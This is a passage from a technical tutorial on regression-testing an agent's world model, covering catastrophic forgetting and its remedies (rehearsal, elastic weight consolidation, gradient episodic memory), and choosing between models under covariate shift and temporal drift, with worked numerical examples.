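Allowing no correct answers to be lost gave up most of the possible improvement. Accepting eight losses added 12 percentage points, and gaining another 18 points required 290 more losses. Where to stop depends on how bad each kind of error is, which the flip rate doesn't measure. A limit on net accuracy would not have revealed this trade-off. Another method in the study lost 62 correct answers, but its accuracy on answerable questions fell by only 0.37 points because it also corrected 41 others.

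Of those 62 losses, 17 were answers that the previous round of training had corrected. That round had corrected 57 answers in total, so the new update undid 30 per cent of those corrections. An agent that revises its model often should therefore track its latest corrections as a separate group, or it may keep fixing the same errors.

### Losses in probabilistic predictions

Right-or-wrong counting fits badly when a model gives probabilities. Suppose we count a prediction as right if it gives the actual outcome a probability above 0.5. A candidate that lowers this probability from 0.51 to 0.49 has a negative flip, while one that lowers it from 0.9 to 0.6 does not, although the second change is much larger. The logarithmic score avoids the cut-off. For each recorded observation $y_t$, let $p_t(y_t)$ be the incumbent's probability and $q_t(y_t)$ the candidate's. The candidate's loss in bits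 is

$$d_t=\log_2\frac{p_t(y_t)}{q_t(y_t)}.$$

This gives 0.06 bits for the first change and 0.58 for the second. A negative value is a gain. Averaging the positive and negative values separately keeps losses and gains from cancelling, as with the two kinds of flip. Sheng and Lu use the same difference to measure how far probabilities have moved, but they apply it to text that one of the models wrote. A regression test should apply it to what the environment returned.

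However, a loss on a single observation is not necessarily an error. Suppose a door opens on 70 per cent of pulls. The incumbent gives "opens" a probability of 0.9, and the candidate gives the correct 0.7. The candidate does 0.36 bits worse each time the door opens and 1.58 bits better each time it stays shut. It therefore loses on 70 per cent of pulls but gains 0.22 bits per pull on average. Eliminating these losses would bring back the incumbent's overconfidence.

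The test should therefore average losses in probability over comparable cases, such as all pulls of the same lever, before counting them against the candidate. The task-by-task measures apply unchanged if $R_{i,j}$ is the average logarithmic score with its sign reversed, so that higher is still better. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato make this kind of comparison in their training method, which allows the average loss on stored examples from each earlier task to fall but not rise. If the candidate gives zero probability to something that happened, the score for that case is infinite, and so is any average that includes it. The test should count such cases separately, because the candidate has ruled out an event that the agent has already seen.

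## Why neural world models forget, and how training can prevent it

When the world model is a neural network, the training method largely determines how much an update forgets.

### How new data overwrite old predictions

Take a tiny model that predicts how many metres a box slides when a robot pushes it:

$$\hat y = a + b\,x,$$

where $x$ is 0 on wood and 1 on ice. The robot starts on wood, where the box slides 1 metre, and learns $a=1$. It has no experience of ice, so $b$ is still 0. Then it moves to an ice rink, where the box slides 3 metres and the model predicts 1.

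Training computes the gradient, the direction in which changing the weights raises the error fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way. If the error is half the squared difference, the gradient on ice is (−2, −2), because both weights contribute equally to the prediction. Training therefore raises both by the same amount until $a=2$ and $b=1$. The model now predicts ice correctly, but it predicts that the box will slide 2 metres on wood. The weights $a=1$ and $b=2$ would have fitted both surfaces, so a lack of capacity did not cause the forgetting.

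In general, let $g$ be the gradient of the error on new data and $g_{\text{old}}$ the gradient on old data. A small training step of size $\eta$ changes the old error to

$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta-\eta g)\approx L_{\text{old}}(\theta)-\eta\,\langle g,g_{\text{old}}\rangle.$$

If the inner product $\langle g,g_{\text{old}}\rangle$ is positive, the step reduces both errors. If it is negative, the step raises the old error, which is called interference. In the box example, $g_{\text{old}}$ is zero at first because the model predicts wood perfectly, so the inner product is also zero and does not predict the harm from the first step. Once $a$ has risen slightly above 1, the inner product is negative, and every further step on ice makes the wood prediction worse.

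A programmer could add a rule for ice and leave the rule for wood alone. A training step usually isn't that local. An edit to a program can still break a shared rule, as it did in AR25, but we can look up which parts of the program use the edited function. In a large network, most predictions depend on many of the same weights, so we usually have to find the damage by testing.

### Rehearsing old experience

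The simplest remedy is to keep some old observations and mix them into the new training data. If the robot trains on pushes from both surfaces, only $a=1$ and $b=2$ bring the error to zero.

An agent that can't store old observations, perhaps for privacy reasons, can generate substitutes. Sun, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Retention for Continual Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, present a method called DRAGO that does this. One network generates situations and actions like those in earlier tasks, and a frozen copy of the old world model, $T_{\text{old}}$, predicts what would follow. The new model $T$ learns from real and generated transitions together:

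$$\mathbb E_{\text{real}}\|s'-T(s,a)\|^2+\lambda\,\mathbb E_{\text{generated}}\|T_{\text{old}}(\hat s,\hat a)-T(\hat s,\hat a)\|^2.$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the weight of the generated data. DRAGO also rewards the agent for visiting places where the old model predicts well but the new one predicts badly, so that the agent collects real data there again.

Sun and colleagues trained agents on sequences of tasks with the same physics but different goals, in a four-room grid world and with two simulated walking bodies. In the grid world, ordinary training left the model accurate only near the current task, while a model trained with DRAGO kept most of its accuracy in earlier rooms. They then gave the walking agents 20 episodes to learn new tasks that combined earlier skills. DRAGO had the highest average reward on six of eight tasks. Its largest lead was in switching from jumping to running backwards,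 where it scored 332, compared with 74 for ordinary continued training and 45 for learning from scratch. Some of its other leads were well within the variation between runs.

In generated rehearsal, the old model supplies the answers, so the new model learns the old model's mistakes. Rehearsing real observations avoids this problem. Sun and colleagues also expect the generator to reproduce earlier data less accurately as tasks accumulate, because each generator learns partly from its predecessor's output.

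### Protecting important weights

Another approach stores no old observations and instead discourages training from changing the weights that mattered for them. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced the best-known version, elastic weight consolidation. After learning task A, the network learns task B by minimising

$$L_{\text{total}}=L_B+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,\big(\theta_i-\theta_i^{\text{old}}\big)^2.$$

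$L_B$ is the error on task B, $\theta_i$ is the current value of weight $i$, $\theta_i^{\text{old}}$ is its value after task A, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly to protect task A. $F_i$, the weight's Fisher information, measures how sensitive the model's predicted probabilities on task A are to that weight. The penalty pulls each weight back toward its old value, and the pull is stronger the further the weight has moved and the larger its $F_i$.

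In the box example, predictions on wood depend on $a$ but not on $b$, so the Fisher information is positive for $a$ and zero for $b$. The spring holds $a$ at 1, and training on ice raises $b$ to 2.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested elastic weight consolidation on handwritten digits, shuffling the pixels differently for each task. With ordinary training, the network forgot the first task as it learned the second. Penalizing changes to every weight equally reduced the forgetting but prevented the network from learning the second task properly. With elastic weight consolidation, the network learned the second task without forgetting the first.

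The penalty is an approximation that treats each weight separately. Suppose the box model has learned both surfaces and we want to protect its prediction for ice, which depends on $a+b$. With $F_a=F_b=\lambda=1$, raising both weights by 0.1 shifts the prediction by 0.2 and raises the error by 0.02, but the penalty is only 0.01. Raising one weight by 0.1 and lowering the other by the same amount doesn't change the prediction, but the penalty is still 0.01.

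### A regression test at every training step

Gradient episodic memory, the training method that Lopez-Paz and Ranzato proposed in 2017, is close to running a regression test inside training. The learner stores a set of examples $M_k$ from each earlier task $k$. While learning task $t$, it minimises the error on the new data subject to

$$\ell(f_\theta,M_k)\le \ell(f_\theta^{\,t-1},M_k)\quad\text{for every } k<t,$$

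where $f_\theta^{\,t-1}$ is the model as it stood before task $t$ and $\ell$ is its average error on the stored examples. An acceptance gate could impose the same condition, with $f_\theta^{\,t-1}$ as the incumbent and $f_\theta$ as the candidate.

Recomputing these errors after every possible step would be slow, so the method compares gradients instead. It computes the gradient $g$ on the new data and a gradient $g_k$ on each stored set. If every inner product $\langle g,g_k\rangle$ is zero or positive, it takes the step using $g$. Otherwise it replaces $g$ with the nearest vector that meets this condition for every stored set.

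Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, simplified this to one condition by using a single gradient, $g_{\text{ref}}$, from a random sample of the whole memory. When $g$ conflicts with it, the corrected gradient is

$$\tilde g=g-\frac{\langle g,g_{\text{ref}}\rangle}{\langle g_{\text{ref}},g_{\text{ref}}\rangle}\,g_{\text{ref}}.$$

Suppose the gradient on the new data is (1, 0) and the memory gradient is (−1, 2):

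- Their inner product is 1 × (−1) + 0 × 2 = −1, so the step would raise the error on the memory.
- The inner product of the memory gradient with itself is (−1)² + 2² = 5.
- The corrected gradient is (1, 0) + (1/5)(−1, 2) = (0.8, 0.4).

The inner product of (0.8, 0.4) with the memory gradient is −0.8 + 0.8 = 0, so to a first approximation the corrected step leaves the old error unchanged. It still reduces the new error, but at 80 per cent of the original rate.

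Averaging the memory into one gradient makes the method faster but can hide harm to one task. Suppose two earlier tasks have gradients (−1, 2) and (3, 0). Their average, (1, 1), has a positive inner product with the step (1, 0), so the simplified method takes that step unchanged and the first task gets worse. The original method, which has a separate condition for each task, would again use (0.8, 0.4).

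Passing this check at every step doesn't guarantee that the finished model will pass a final test. The gradients describe only small steps, and the stored examples may not represent the whole task. In Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's experiments with 20 rotated-digit recognition tasks, gradient episodic memory reached 86 per cent accuracy after one pass through each task's data, compared with 55 per cent for elastic weight consolidation. Its backward transfer, the average change in accuracy on earlier tasks, was slightly positive. With five passes per task, its accuracy rose to 89 per cent, but its backward transfer fell to −0.02.

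All these remedies preserve the model's old behaviour, even when it is no longer worth keeping. If somebody has waxed the wooden floor, for example, the remedies will make it harder for the model to learn the change unless the agent first removes the outdated evidence.

### Why the memory must be divided

Once a model has rehearsed an observation, its accuracy on that observation is poor evidence of what else it remembers. *Rehearsal revealed* (2021) confirmed that networks overfit the stored examples they rehearse. In *A simple but strong baseline for online continual learning* (2022), a network that had learned a second image-recognition task with repeated rehearsal had a loss of 2.1 on stored images from the first task and 7.9 on test images from the same task. An acceptance gate that used the stored images would have badly underestimated the forgetting.

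The same caution applies to the examples stored in gradient episodic memory. They limit which steps training can take, so the resulting model may fit them better than it fits the rest of the task, even though the method doesn't try to reduce their error. Observations used to choose $\lambda$ in elastic weight consolidation also influence the candidate.

The agent therefore needs one part of its memory for rehearsal and another for testing. It should assign each episode, or a larger unit if the task requires it, to one part when recording it. The assignment should be permanent because a neural candidate usually starts from the incumbent's weights, so an episode used to train the incumbent can influence every later model that starts from those weights, even if the agent never rehearses it again.

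The test part must be large enough to detect the losses that matter. If a model predicts 90 per cent of cases correctly, the standard error of its measured accuracy is 3 percentage points with 100 independent test cases and 1.5 with 400. Setting these cases aside leaves fewer for rehearsal, but more rehearsal isn't always better. *Understanding the Role of Rehearsal Scale in Continual Learning* (2026) presents a theoretical analysis in which extra rehearsal can make it harder for a model with many spare parameters to adapt to a new task.

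### How the remedies compare on world models

A third kind of remedy stores different knowledge in separate weights. Separate box models for wood and ice can't interfere with each other, but the agent must choose the right one, and neither model benefits from what the other has learned.

In *Benchmarking World Models for Continual Learning on Compositional Tasks*, Zhou, Watson and colleagues (2026) compared all three approaches on a simulated robot arm. They built six sequences of tasks, each ending with a task that combines the earlier ones. In one sequence, the robot learns to pick up and place a cube, then to open a drawer, and finally to open the drawer and put the cube inside. Scores run from 0 for failure to 100 for a scripted expert, and they ran each experiment with three random seeds.

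They applied four training methods to two world models, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2:

- **Ordinary training** forgot the most, although it learned the final task quickly.
- **Rehearsal**, using 5 per cent of each earlier task's transitions, roughly halved the forgetting and learned the final task fastest.
- **Elastic weight consolidation** forgot more than PackNet and learned the final task more slowly than a model starting from scratch.
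- **PackNet** reserves and freezes 25 per cent of the remaining free weights after each task. It forgot almost nothing, but only 32 per cent of the weights are still free after four tasks ($0.75^4\approx0.32$).

The kind of change also mattered. This table gives the average loss on earlier tasks across the four methods, so lower is better:

| What the final task combines | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|
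| Different actions in a familiar scene | 5.9 | 32.2 |
| Familiar actions on objects that look different | 11.8 | 57.8 |
| Both | 30.1 | 68.7 |

DreamerV3 learns to reconstruct the camera images and TD-MPC2 does not. Zhou and colleagues suggest that reconstruction makes DreamerV3 retain details that the current task doesn't need. This is plausible, but the two models differ in other ways too.

Another approach is a modular world model that adds three small networks, called experts, for each task and freezes the earlier ones. A router learns how much weight to give each expert. In tests with an image encoder trained beforehand on demonstrations of every task, the modular model lost 3.9 points on earlier tasks, compared with 35.0 for TD-MPC2 with the same encoder. Both learned the final task at about the same speed, but the modular model's advantage disappeared when the encoder had to learn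 during the task sequence. Freezing an expert helps little if the encoder keeps changing what the expert's inputs mean, and an agent can't train its encoder beforehand on tasks it hasn't met.

### When the world model remembers and the agent forgets

The benchmark measures how well the robot performs its tasks, so a lower score may not mean the world model's predictions got worse. Nijjer (2026), in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, separately tested the parts of a version of DreamerV3 that learned four grid-world tasks in order, and kept and continued to rehearse every observation. Its actor, the part that chooses actions, learned from the world model's predictions.

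The agent finished with good scores on three tasks but failed the second, crossing a room with obstacles. It scored 0.35, 0.51 and 0.25 in three runs, against a pass mark of 0.6. Nijjer then measured how well the world model still distinguished rewarded steps from unrewarded ones on that task. This ability was 0.99, 1.06 and 1.01 times its level just after the model learned the task. The model's predictions of when episodes end were also intact.

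To test whether this knowledge was enough to restore the skill, Nijjer froze the world model and retrained only the actor on imagined episodes. Standard reinforcement learning, which adjusts the actor to earn more reward, failed in all three runs. Training the actor to copy the best quarter of the imagined episodes succeeded in all three, without new interaction with the environment. The probes didn't directly measure the accuracy of predicted frames, but the recovery is strong evidence that the world model had kept enough information to retrain the actor.

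A regression test based only on task scores would have made the actor's failure look like the world model's. Testing predictions and behaviour separately therefore makes sense, as does retraining the actor before rejecting a world model whose predictions are still good. But this conclusion depends on rehearsal. Without rehearsal, the world model's internal representation was overwritten too, and scores on the first of two tasks fell from 0.96 to 0.00, 0.27 and 0.12. The experiments also cover only small grid worlds and three runs per method.

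Nijjer found that the world model's internal representation shifted even with rehearsal. The parts that kept training adapted to the shift, but an old actor with frozen weights would have responded wrongly to the new representation. The same problem may affect the robot benchmark, because Zhou and colleagues froze the parts that choose actions for each task and later combined them with the updated world model. Some of the measured forgetting could therefore come from a mismatch between the two, similar to a faulty readout, rather than from lost knowledge about how objects move.

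Copying good imagined episodes throughout training prevented the original failure. The agent passed all four tasks in all three runs, and all eight in a longer sequence. An agent that copied successful real episodes also passed the four-task test, but its average score on the previously forgotten task was 0.68, compared with 0.82 for imagined episodes. The episodes to copy had to be selected carefully. In one task with lava, an early scoring rule kept counting predicted rewards after an episode should have ended, and the agent walked into the lava in 10 to 38 per cent of the episodes selected.

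### Failing in a new place without forgetting

A model can also fail in a new setting because it never learned a rule in a form that transfers. In *Before We Adapt*, Mesbah and Wu (2026) trained two kinds of agent in one room of a grid world, froze their weights and measured their prediction errors in other rooms. The rules for turning and moving were the same in every room. Since the weights didn't change, forgetting could not explain any increase in error.

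The result depended on what the agents observed. Errors increased in unfamiliar rooms when the agents received their global coordinates, even if Mesbah and Wu had only moved the original room to new coordinates without changing its layout. Errors stayed much more stable when the agents received distances to nearby obstacles. The pattern held for both agents across six random seeds. A model that ties "forward moves one cell" to particular coordinates may have to relearn the rule in each room, which gives training more chances to disturb old predictions.

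Some errors came from missing information. Coordinates don't reveal where the obstacles are in a new layout, so even a model with the right rule for movement can't always predict whether the agent will hit one. To diagnose forgetting, we should compare the incumbent and candidate in the old room. The incumbent's error in the new room measures how well its knowledge transfers.

### Staying close to the original model

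For language models, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that forgetting depends on how far training moves the model's outputs. They compared supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce given answers, with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers among those the model produces itself. At similar performance on the new task, reinforcement learning forgot much less. They measured the distance from the original model $\pi_0$ to the trained model $\pi$ on the new task by

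$$\mathbb E_{x\sim\text{new task}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x))\big].$$

KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. It is zero when they are identical.

The explanation starts from the fact that a task may have several correct answers. Suppose an image shows an even digit and any even number is a correct response. The original model gives "4" a probability of 0.6, "8" a probability of 0.2, and odd digits the remaining 0.2. Reinforcement learning tends to remove the wrong answers and keep the proportions of the right ones, which gives 0.75 and 0.25. Supervised training on the label "8" pushes that answer towards 1. Both models are always right, but the first is 0.32 bits from the original and the second is 2.32 bits away. (These figures use the KL divergence with the two models swapped, as in Shenfeld and colleagues' proof.)

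In a small image-recognition experiment based on this idea, distance on the new task explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting, while weight changes adjusted for importance by Fisher information explained only 58 per cent. In a 3-billion-parameter language model, distance explained 71 per cent. The researchers also constructed supervised labels that gave perfect accuracy with the smallest possible change from the original model. Training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the choice of training answers seems to matter more than the training algorithm.

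Results from other models support that interpretation. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares a Gemma model with a small Qwen model, both fine-tuned on answers from a larger Qwen model. The small Qwen model forgot much less, probably because the answers were closer to what it would have written itself. On one difficult science benchmark, the small Qwen model also beat the models trained with reinforcement learning.

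Later evidence is less favourable to distance on the new task as a general predictor. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between distance and forgetting across its models, methods and datasets. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, then trained models that process images and text on five recent tasks in order. For the 4-billion-parameter model, average accuracy over the five tasks was:

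| Training method | Just after learning each task | After all five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% |
| GRPO (reinforcement learning) | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| GRPO with a penalty on new-task distance | 58.7% | 52.2% |
| GSPO (reinforcement learning) | 70.1% | 55.9% |
| CPO (Luo and colleagues' method) | 69.7% | 67.3% |

Reinforcement learning still caused less forgetting than supervised training, but scores fell by 11 to 14 points without a penalty. Penalising distance on the new task helped in this case, although Luo and colleagues found no consistent gain in final accuracy across three model sizes.

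They argue that the relevant distance is on inputs from the old tasks, and prove that

$$|\text{change in old-task reward}|\le B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar D_{\text{old}}},$$

where $B$ is the range of possible rewards, $H$ the maximum length of an answer in tokens and $\bar D_{\text{old}}$ the average divergence per token on old tasks, in natural-log units. With rewards between 0 and 1 and answers of up to 100 tokens, a divergence of 0.0002 limits the loss to 0.1. A divergence of 0.02 gives a limit of 1, which tells us nothing. Distance on the new task can stand in for $\bar D_{\text{old}}$ only if the old and new tasks are similar enough.

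CPO approximates this old-task distance without storing old data. It marks the weights that moved most during each earlier task and penalises further changes to them. Protecting randomly chosen weights instead gave a final accuracy of only 56.2 per cent, so the choice of weights matters.

These experiments concern models that choose answers or actions. A language model used as a world model has less freedom because the environment determines the observation it must predict, although it may still reach that prediction through different lines of reasoning. An agent that has recorded past inputs and outcomes can also measure directly how its model's predictions on those inputs have changed, and use the outcomes to tell which changes fixed errors and which introduced them.

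## Choosing a model when the world has changed

Recorded outcomes are a sound test of a candidate only while they still describe the world. To see what can change, split the probability of a recorded step into two factors:

$$p(h,a,o)=p(h,a)\,p(o\mid h,a).$$

The first factor is how often the agent meets history $h$ and takes action $a$, and the second is what it then observes. If only the first changes, statisticians call this covariate shift. For example, a delivery robot that moves from an office to a hospital rides in lifts more often, but the lifts work as before. If the second changes, they call this concept drift, as when somebody reprograms the lifts so that the same button leads to a different floor.

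The kind of change can depend on what the model observes. If a wall moves, the same step from the same place now has a different result for a model that receives only coordinates, but for a model that receives distances to nearby walls, the rule is unchanged and only the mix of situations is new. Mesbah and Wu make a related distinction between an environment's rules and its layout. They suggest that an agent should reuse its model when the relevant rules still hold, adapt it when only some do, and learn from scratch when it meets new rules.

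### A door that opens the other way

Suppose an agent pushed a door 900 times and it always opened. Then somebody rehung the door. In 100 new observations, the door stayed shut all 50 times the agent pushed it and opened all 50 times the agent pulled it. The incumbent model's rule is that only pushing opens the door, and the candidate model's rule is that only pulling does.

| Correct predictions | 900 old pushes | 50 new pushes | 50 new pulls | Total |
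|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 900 | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| Candidate | 0 | 50 | 50 | 10% |

A test that weights every observation equally keeps the incumbent model, even though it is now wrong every time. The agent would need another 800 new observations before the two totals were equal.

Testing on the 100 new observations alone gives the right answer about the door. But a neural network trained only on those observations would also score 100 per cent, even if it had forgotten how levers and stairs work. The agent needs a way to decide which old observations still apply.

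### When only the mix of situations changes

Under covariate shift, all the old outcomes are still correct, but some situations are over-represented. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, correct for this by weighting each validation error. For a model with loss $\ell_i$ on held-out observation $i$, the estimate is

$$\hat R=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,\ell_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{p_{\text{new}}(h_i,a_i)}{p_{\text{old}}(h_i,a_i)}.$$

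A situation that will be three times as common in future gets a weight of 3. The estimate is right on average because the old frequencies cancel:

$$\sum_{h,a} p_{\text{old}}(h,a)\,\frac{p_{\text{new}}(h,a)}{p_{\text{old}}(h,a)}\,\ell(h,a)=\sum_{h,a} p_{\text{new}}(h,a)\,\ell(h,a).$$

Here $\ell(h,a)$ is the average loss in that situation, and this average must be the same before and after the shift. The argument works for any loss function and any kind of model.

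Suppose a robot's held-out record has 900 moves on carpet and 100 on tiles, but the robot will soon spend 80 per cent of its time on tiles. Each carpet move gets a weight of 0.2/0.9 = 0.22, and each tile move gets 0.8/0.1 = 8.

| Accuracy | Carpet | Tiles | Unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 95% | 60% | 91.5% | 67% |
| Candidate | 90% | 80% | 89% | 82% |

Weighting reverses the choice, but it also makes the result noisier, because 100 tile moves now supply most of the score. A common measure of this is the effective sample size,

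$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which here is about 155. The weighted score is roughly as noisy as an unweighted score from 155 observations, although the record has 1,000.

Sugiyama and his co-authors tried the method on a small regression problem, fitting straight lines to a curve. The training points lay mostly around 1 and the test points around 2. They used validation to choose how strongly the fit should favour training points typical of the test region. The average test error was 0.077 with weighted validation, 0.356 with ordinary validation, and 0.069 with the best possible choices. Estimating the weights from 100 unlabelled test points increased the error only slightly.

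That problem had one input variable, but an agent's situations may be whole screens or long histories, whose frequencies are much harder to estimate. *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection* (Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues, 2007) therefore estimates the ratio directly instead of estimating two distributions and dividing. An agent can also group situations coarsely, such as by room or type of object, and compare how often each group occurs, as in the carpet example. This is reasonable if the models' accuracy doesn't vary much within a group.

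### Conditions missing from the record

The weights are finite only if the record contains every situation that will occur. Suppose 30 per cent of the robot's future moves will be on ice, where it has never been. No weight can make up for the missing observations, so the weighted score leaves ice out. The average weight should be close to 1, but here it would be 0.7, which is a warning sign. Rescaling the weights to average 1, as many programs do, removes this sign.

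Such gaps can arise because the agent used the incumbent to choose its actions. Suppose an agent using the incumbent pushes a door on 99 of every 100 visits and pulls it on the other. If plans made with the candidate always pull, each recorded pull gets a weight of 100 and each push gets 0. A record of 1,000 visits then provides only about ten useful observations. If the agent never pulled, the record provides none, as with the red tile that an agent always avoids.

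The agent can fill the gap by trying the missing action. If it can't do that before choosing a model, it has to guess from the conditions it knows. Researchers who study domain generalisation face the same problem with images. Their models learn from several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches, then classify images from an unseen domain.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argue that choosing a model is at least as hard as fitting one in this setting, because every method of choosing assumes something about how the new domain relates to the old ones. They compared three methods:

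- **Hold back part of every known domain** and pick the model with the best pooled score. This assumes that the new domain resembles the known ones.
- **Leave out one whole domain at a time**, pick the settings with the best average score on the omitted domains, and retrain on all of them. This assumes that the known and new domains come from one wider population.
- **Score the models on the new domain.** They treat this as an oracle and not as a valid way to run a benchmark, since the new domain is supposed to be unseen.

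"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" compares nine algorithms on seven datasets, using 45,900 trained networks. Carefully tuned ordinary training on the pooled data did as well as the methods designed for new domains. It also beat the best published result on the PACS dataset, with 85.7 per cent accuracy against 84.5, though part of that lead may come from using a larger network than most earlier work.

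Pooled training is still hard to beat. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) calls its effectiveness a persistent puzzle and cites a recent result in which ERM++, a better-tuned version, outperformed all the latest methods on the same benchmark. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) cites the 2020 finding as its reason for re-examining methods that combine several kinds of input. Researchers still choose models by testing them on data held back from each known domain, as in *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026).

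Choosing a model by its score on known domains can forfeit much of the available gain on a new one. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) compares the version of a network that scored best on known domains with the version from the same training run that scored best on the new domain. With three techniques combined, choosing on known domains captured about 53 per cent of the available gain in one test setting and 26 per cent in the other. One network was 1.03 points worse than ordinary training when chosen on known domains, but 2.80 points better when chosen on the new one. These figures overstate the loss somewhat, because the best test score among many versions is partly due to luck.

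An agent about to enter a new building should therefore include among its candidates a simple model trained on all its past buildings. It should also expect the ranking of candidates to change once it has some observations from the new building.

### When the same action has a new result

Weighting by situation does not help with the rehung door, because the old outcomes don't reflect how the door works now. The usual remedy is a rolling window, which scores models only on the most recent periods. A long window may include outcomes from before the change, which bias the score, while a short one contains few observations, which makes the score noisy. The best length depends on when and how much the world changed, which the agent doesn't know.

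Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, choose the length from the data. Let $\mu$ be a model's true average loss today, $\mu_j$ its average loss in period $j$, and $\hat\mu_k$ its measured average over the last $k$ periods. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|\hat\mu_k-\mu|\le \underbrace{\max_{j\text{ in window}}|\mu_j-\mu|}_{\text{bias}}+\underbrace{\sigma_k\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n_k}}+\frac{2M\ln(2/\delta)}{3n_k}}_{\text{noise}}.$$

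Here $n_k$ is the number of observations in the window, $\sigma_k$ measures how much the losses vary within periods, and $M$ is the range of possible losses. The agent can estimate the noise from the spread of the losses. It can't compute the bias, which depends on the unknown $\mu$, but it can look for signs of bias by comparing each window with the shorter ones inside it:

1. For each window $k$, compute the average $\hat\mu_k$ and a noise margin $\hat\psi_k$.
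2. For each shorter window $i$, take the gap between the two averages and subtract both margins. Whatever remains is more than noise can easily explain.
3. Take the largest remainder, or zero if none is positive, as the estimated bias $\hat\phi_k$.
4. Use the window with the smallest $\hat\phi_k+\hat\psi_k$.

To compare two models, Han and her co-authors apply this procedure to the difference between their losses. Suppose the candidate's measured advantage in accuracy, in percentage points, is as follows, and for brevity consider only three windows:

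| Window | Candidate's advantage | Noise margin | Estimated bias | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | +10 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| 4 days | +8 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 16 days | −5 | 3 | 4 | 7 |

The 16-day average differs from the 4-day average by 13 points. Their margins add up to 9, which leaves 4 points of apparent bias. The procedure uses the 4-day window and selects the candidate. With the 16-day window, it would have kept the incumbent.

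Comparing differences also keeps older observations useful for choosing between two models when a change affects both equally. If the lights go out and both models' error rates rise by ten points, the difference between them stays the same.

The procedure guarantees that, with high probability, the error of the chosen average is within a constant and a logarithmic factor of the smallest sum of bias and noise over all windows. If the world changed once, $K$ periods ago, the agent does nearly as well as if it had known $K$. If the true average drifts by at most $\Delta$ per period, with one observation in each, the best window is around $\Delta^{-2/3}$ periods long and the error is around $\Delta^{1/3}$. With $\Delta=0.001$, the window is about 100 periods long and the error is about 0.1. The agent doesn't need to know $\Delta$. To choose among $m>2$ models, the procedure runs a knockout tournament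 of $m-1$ comparisons.

Han and colleagues tried the procedure on two real records. One task was to estimate what share of new machine-learning papers concern deep learning, which drifts slowly. The other was to predict the prices of flats in Dubai, which moved abruptly. Lower is better in both columns:

| Validation window | Paper topics (excess error × 1,000) | Flat prices (squared error) |
|---|---|---|
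| 1 period | 6.7 | 0.071 |
| 4 periods | 4.5 | 0.069 |
| 16 periods | 2.4 | 0.071 |
| 64 periods | 1.7 | 0.091 |
| 256 periods | 1.9 | 0.095 |
| Adaptive | 2.4 | 0.071 |

The adaptive window was far from the worst on both records, though it was not the best on either. A fixed window of 16 periods did equally well on both, but nobody could have known that beforehand. The experiments used simpler noise margins than the theorem requires, so they show that the method works in practice but don't test the theorem's guarantee.

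The theory assumes independent observations, but an agent's successive steps are not independent. Treating each step as a separate observation would make the noise margins too small. It is safer to average within each episode and treat each average as one observation.

### Newer ways to use old data

*Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2025) replaces the window with an estimate based on wavelets, which represent a series as a sum of short pulses of different lengths. In tests on housing data, this helped most when only 1 per cent of the data was available for validation.

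The length of the useful record should sometimes also affect what kind of model the agent builds. A complex model needs a lot of data, and there may not be enough after a recent change. In *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction*, Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2025) chose the type of model and its training window together, using pairwise comparisons and a tournament like the one above. They predicted returns on 17 groups of American shares from 1990 to 2016. Their method explained 4.9 per cent of the variation in returns, 14 per cent more than the best fixed window and over twice as much as a method that validated only on recent data. The gains were largest in recessions. In the 1990 recession, their method explained 2.7 per cent of the variation, compared with 0.9 per cent for the shortest fixed window, while the medium and long windows did worse than always predicting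 zero. These results are a reason for an agent to include a simple candidate model fitted to the period since the change.

Another option is to keep all the old data but give it less weight as it ages. Baranovski (2026) derives an error bound for this approach in *Fold Weighting for Cross-Validation Under Continuous Distributional Drift*, and it has the same trade-off as a window. Moving weight towards recent periods reduces the part of the bound due to drift, but concentrating it on a few periods increases the part due to noise. If the weight halves every five periods, a long record gives about as much noise as an equally weighted average over 14 periods.

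In American earnings data, the best single predictor of pay changed from sex to education in 1983 and stayed that way. With 2,000 workers sampled per year, validation on the latest year alone picked up the change first. Validation with weights that halved every five years took until 1988, and validation with equal weights took until 1990. With 100 workers or fewer per year, the latest year alone was too noisy and did three to four times worse than the halving weights.

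In flight data, departure hour was the best single predictor of delays in 137 of 186 months, and other predictors took the lead only briefly. Validation on the latest month kept switching to a predictor that was about to lose its lead. With at least 250 flights per month, equal weights did best. The halving weights were never the worst of the three methods on either record, so they are a sensible default when an agent can't tell whether a change will last. However, with 250 flights per month, their excess error was 2.4 times that of the best decay rate.

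### Has the world changed, or is the candidate wrong?

A window helps the agent choose a model, but it doesn't explain why the candidate failed on an old observation. The simplest diagnostic is to score both models on the same old and recent held-out observations:

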